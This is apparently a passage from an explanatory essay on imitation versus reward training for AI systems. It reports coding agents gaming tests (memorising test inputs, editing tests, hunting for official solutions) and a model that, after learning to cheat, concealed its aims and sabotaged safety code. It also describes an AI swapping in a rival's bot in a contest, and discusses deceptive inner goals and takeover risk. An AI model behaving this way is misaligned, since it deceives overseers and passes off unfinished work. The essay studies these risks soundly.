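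Nearly everyone in a chess database is trying to win, but people write for many different reasons. The training text may include a scam email, a bank's warning that quotes the email, and a novel in which a con artist writes one. A good predictor must continue each one differently, so training a model to imitate people doesn't specify which people to imitate or what those people are doing. Text also often omits the work that led to it. A Minecraft recording includes the player's wandering before the waterfall, but a published proof rarely includes the approaches that failed.

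A language model can also take instructions. Maia-2 has a setting for the player's rating, but a user can ask a language model for almost anything in a sentence. Sony's team had to rewrite penalties and retrain Sophy to stop it shoving other cars, whereas a programmer can tell a language model "don't change the tests". As with a written reward, somebody has to think of that instruction, and a model may not follow it if training has rewarded passing the tests by any means. But the model's training text gives it a great deal of information about what people usually mean by a request, which the boat lacked.

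### Passing the tests without doing the task

Most of the evidence on written rewards comes from programming, where developers can run many tests automatically. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes correct code that fails the tests from wrong code that passes them. It treats reward hacking as a special case of wrong code passing, in which the agent actively looks for a way to get past the tests, for example by finding the official solution online.

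*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems in a setting that made cheating easy. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly in some cases. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could edit both their solution and the tests that checked it. During training, models stopped solving the problems honestly, even though they were able to, and turned to exploits that earned a high reward for little effort.

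More can go wrong in longer tasks. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write 30 programs, from a small tool for reading data files to the core of an operating system. The agents could run one set of tests as they worked, while a second, hidden set combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests tried each command separately and the hidden ones used several in one query. The researchers subtracted the hidden pass rate from the visible one, so an agent that passed 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones would have a gap of 38 points.

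Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. On tasks where the researchers' own version was under 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 points. On tasks where it was over 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, with an agent passing every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table that stored the test inputs.

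Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that properly implements each feature but can't make them work together also has a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which inability explains at least as well as gaming does. The table of memorised inputs is much clearer evidence of exploitation than the average gap.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) looked at what agents did rather than how their code scored. Each model made three attempts at each of 20 difficult changes to three large open-source projects. Gui removed the official solutions from the machine and cut off the internet. Nearly every model still went looking for the answer at some point, typically after an honest attempt had stalled, and searched more widely when the most likely places were empty. Models rarely did this on easy problems. Gui did not count routine browsing of a project's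 history or solutions a model remembered from its training text.

Gui attributes this shortcut to training environments that leaked the answers. That is plausible, but the study only compared finished models, so it can't show where the shortcut came from. The models could also have learned it by imitating human programmers, who check whether somebody has already fixed a bug.

Language models have shown similar behaviour in small games. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts grid worlds designed in 2017 to test the safety of reinforcement-learning agents. It concludes that reward hacking is a structural result of having capable models optimise a stand-in for the real goal, rather than a quirk of particular training choices.

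### Can cheating on tests spread?

The boat's circling did no harm outside CoastRunners. A language model uses the same network for every task, so learning to cheat at programming could change how it behaves on other tasks.

In an experiment Anthropic reported in November 2025, researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on exploitable programming tasks from the company's real training process. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests. For example, it sometimes concealed its aims and sabotaged code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the programming tasks was acceptable, it still exploited them, but the bad behaviour in unrelated tests mostly disappeared.

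No such sentence could have affected the boat. One explanation is that the model's training text links cheating with other dishonesty, because people who cheat in stories and news reports are often dishonest in other ways. Permission to cheat would weaken that link. If so, both imitation and the reward contributed to the problem.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether training on documents can give models similar protection. The researchers trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, including one that retells the story of the boat. They taught the models to reward hack using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. An instruction given with the task may therefore work where training on documents doesn't, though the two experiments also differ in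 other ways.

Researchers disagree about how far reward hacking spreads. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says recent evidence suggests that it generalises widely, while *Countdown-Code* treats its spread beyond programming as an open question.

### A StarCraft contest in October 2026

In the online contest StarSkirmish, each language model gets an hour to write a C++ program that plays StarCraft: Brood War as the Protoss, one of the game's three races. Kotzer (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* that on 2 October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was struggling against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written bot called Pluto. Astra downloaded Stardust, one of the strongest human-written bots, and tried to use it in place of its own. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's earlier code and let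 it continue.

It isn't clear how well Astra did afterwards. According to Kotzer, McPheeters said a few hours later that Astra could beat top bots. But Slashdot's 2026 post under the same headline quotes McPheeters, two days after the match, asking whether Astra could avoid a 0–1000 record and answering that it could not.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) reports a debate over whether this was cheating or problem-solving. Kicevski's *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (2026) says the task was to build a bot, not import one. But none of these reports quotes Astra's instructions, so we can't tell from them whether it had been told not to use other people's code. If the instruction was simply to win, downloading the best available bot was a reasonable way to follow it, and programmers routinely reuse each other's code.

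The contest exists to compare the models' programming skill. Match results were only a stand-in for that skill, and a win by Stardust would not have measured it. But this was one incident in an informal contest, and nobody measured how often models do this or what in Astra's training led to it. Gui's experiment is much better evidence. McPheeters might also have been able to prevent the problem with one clear sentence, which the boat's designers could not have done.

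### What imitation passes on

Training a model to predict text also has drawbacks, because people often write things that are wrong. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans tested language models on questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. A model that predicts people better also predicts their mistakes better. It may still represent the information needed to avoid those mistakes, as *Playing Dumb* found with Maia-2.

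In 2025 Binz and colleagues trained a language model on more than ten million choices that people had made in psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did. It also copies people's biases, which is useful to a researcher simulating participants but a drawback for anyone who wants advice. The team trained it specifically to copy such choices, though, so the result doesn't show how biased an ordinary assistant is.

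Training on ratings can add other faults. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* gives the flattering tone of some OpenAI chat models in 2025 as an example. People may rate agreement highly even when a correction would help them more, a little like the Atari judges who rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring.

Reward training seems to have an advantage when the rules change. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues had models combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but in one test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Reward training improved results under the new rule too, while further training on worked answers made them worse. Training on worked answers first was still useful, because without this imitation step a model might not give answers in a form the checker could read.

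That comparison suits hand-written rewards because, as in Go, a program can check exactly whether an answer is right. It is good evidence about skill, but weak evidence about which method would better preserve tact, or a convention that nobody had written into the check.

### The safety argument for imitation

Some researchers favour imitation because they think it would remain safe in a very capable system. In 2015 blog posts about mimicry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in its place and then does it. This is appealing because a close copy of a person should not do anything that the person would be very unlikely to do.

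Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this to the risk of human extinction:

1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who did so would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor copy of a person, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably be a good copy.

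They contrast this with agents that plan over the long term and learn to be as competent, rather than as human-like, as possible. They think extinction is a plausible outcome if such an agent is sufficiently capable. The argument doesn't establish that an imitator will be honest or give good advice.

People do plenty of harm short of causing extinction, and a faithful copy would do it about as often as they do. If one person in a million would commit fraud in some situation, a copy put in that situation a hundred million times a day would commit fraud about 100 times a day. Developers can choose whom to copy, but then they have to decide who behaves well enough, as Forza's developers did with drivers.

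Nobody knows what most people would do with absolute power, because nobody has had it. This matters less for one good copy of a person working at human speed, because the copy would probably be no better at seizing control than the person. That argument is weaker for millions of fast copies working together, a situation no person has ever been in.

The copy won't be exact, and training is bad at removing very rare errors. Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a million to something no person would do. Its other probabilities are then too low by about one part in a million, which lowers the cloning objective by about 0.000001 per decision. Training will hardly correct that, but over a billion decisions the model will make that error about 1,000 times.

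A single slip would not be enough for a model to take over the world. If that took ten such slips in a row, and they were independent, the chance would be one in 10⁶⁰. But they may not be independent, because one strange action puts the model in a situation its training data didn't cover, like the copying driver close to the wall, and this makes the next error more likely.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) offer a remedy for this in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator is designed to underestimate the probability of each action and use the remainder to ask the person for help. If it were confident only that a driver would brake at least 70% of the time and swerve at least 20%, it would brake 70% of the time, swerve 20%, and ask for help the other 10%. They proved a limit on how likely an event can become under the imitator if it would be unlikely with the person always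 in charge. The requests for help also quickly become rarer. The exact method takes far too much computation for a large language model, so developers would need an approximation, which the proof might not cover.

### Could a good imitator contain something dangerous?

To predict a person who is making a plan, a model may need to be able to plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that very good prediction also requires choosing what to think about. If a process inside the model made those choices, its goal would be accurate prediction, and it might find that controlling the world was the best way to achieve that goal.

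Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process would only ever have affected the calculation it was part of. The simplest account of its own influence would stop there, so it would have no reason to consider actions in the outside world. They also point out that a model can work out a plan without carrying it out. If it simulates somebody ordering computers by email, the plan is only numbers in memory until something sends the emails. Coding agents have tools that carry out what they write, but training a pure imitator still pushes its output towards what the person would do, whatever plans it computed along the way.

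Hubinger and colleagues (2019) described a harder case, in which an inner process has its own goal, behaves well during training to avoid being changed, and pursues the goal later. Cohen and Hutter argue that in an imitator, this process would contribute nothing during training except to approve the correct imitation every time, so training should tend to replace it with something simpler that always approves. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

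Other objections are about what a model would learn to imitate. The researcher David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal as well as possible" may be a simpler description of people's actions than "achieve it as a person would", so a model might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter answer that the data would count against that description, because behaving optimally would include taking over the world just to be sure of success, and no person has ever done that. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that continues a story about a superintelligence seizing power. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can describe such a takeover but can't write a plan that would work, so a good copy of the author couldn't either.

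These replies apply to a model that has only learned to imitate. Reward training can draw on knowledge that the imitator left unused, as retraining Maia-2's output layer did. The penalty for departing from the imitator may not keep the result safe. Cohen and colleagues argue that this penalty becomes unreliable when the imitator allows for its own uncertainty. In an unfamiliar situation, there are many actions that such an imitator can't rule out. The penalty for always taking one of them is small, as it was for the recipe-book trick in Minecraft, so the agent can choose whichever earns the most reward.

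### Would anyone use a pure imitator?

A safe imitator won't help much if everyone uses something more capable. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that even a perfect imitator can only do as well as its source, and that imitators surpass people mostly by working faster and more consistently. It therefore predicts that imitation is unlikely to remain competitive in the long run, which fits AlphaGo Zero's victory over a network trained on human games. The paper also suggests that imitators could serve as research assistants and help make other systems safe.

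*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes having a model predict what somebody it has never encountered would write, such as a better researcher than any alive today. This could get more from the model than copying the people in its data, but it would still be limited to what some conceivable person could do. The prediction would also be far from anything in the training data, where an imitator's errors are hardest to check.

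Cohen and Hutter suggest changing the competition by having regulators restrict the spread of long-term planning agents without heavily burdening imitators. Regulators would then have to decide how much reward training an imitator can receive before the restrictions apply, and today's assistants have already had a lot of it.
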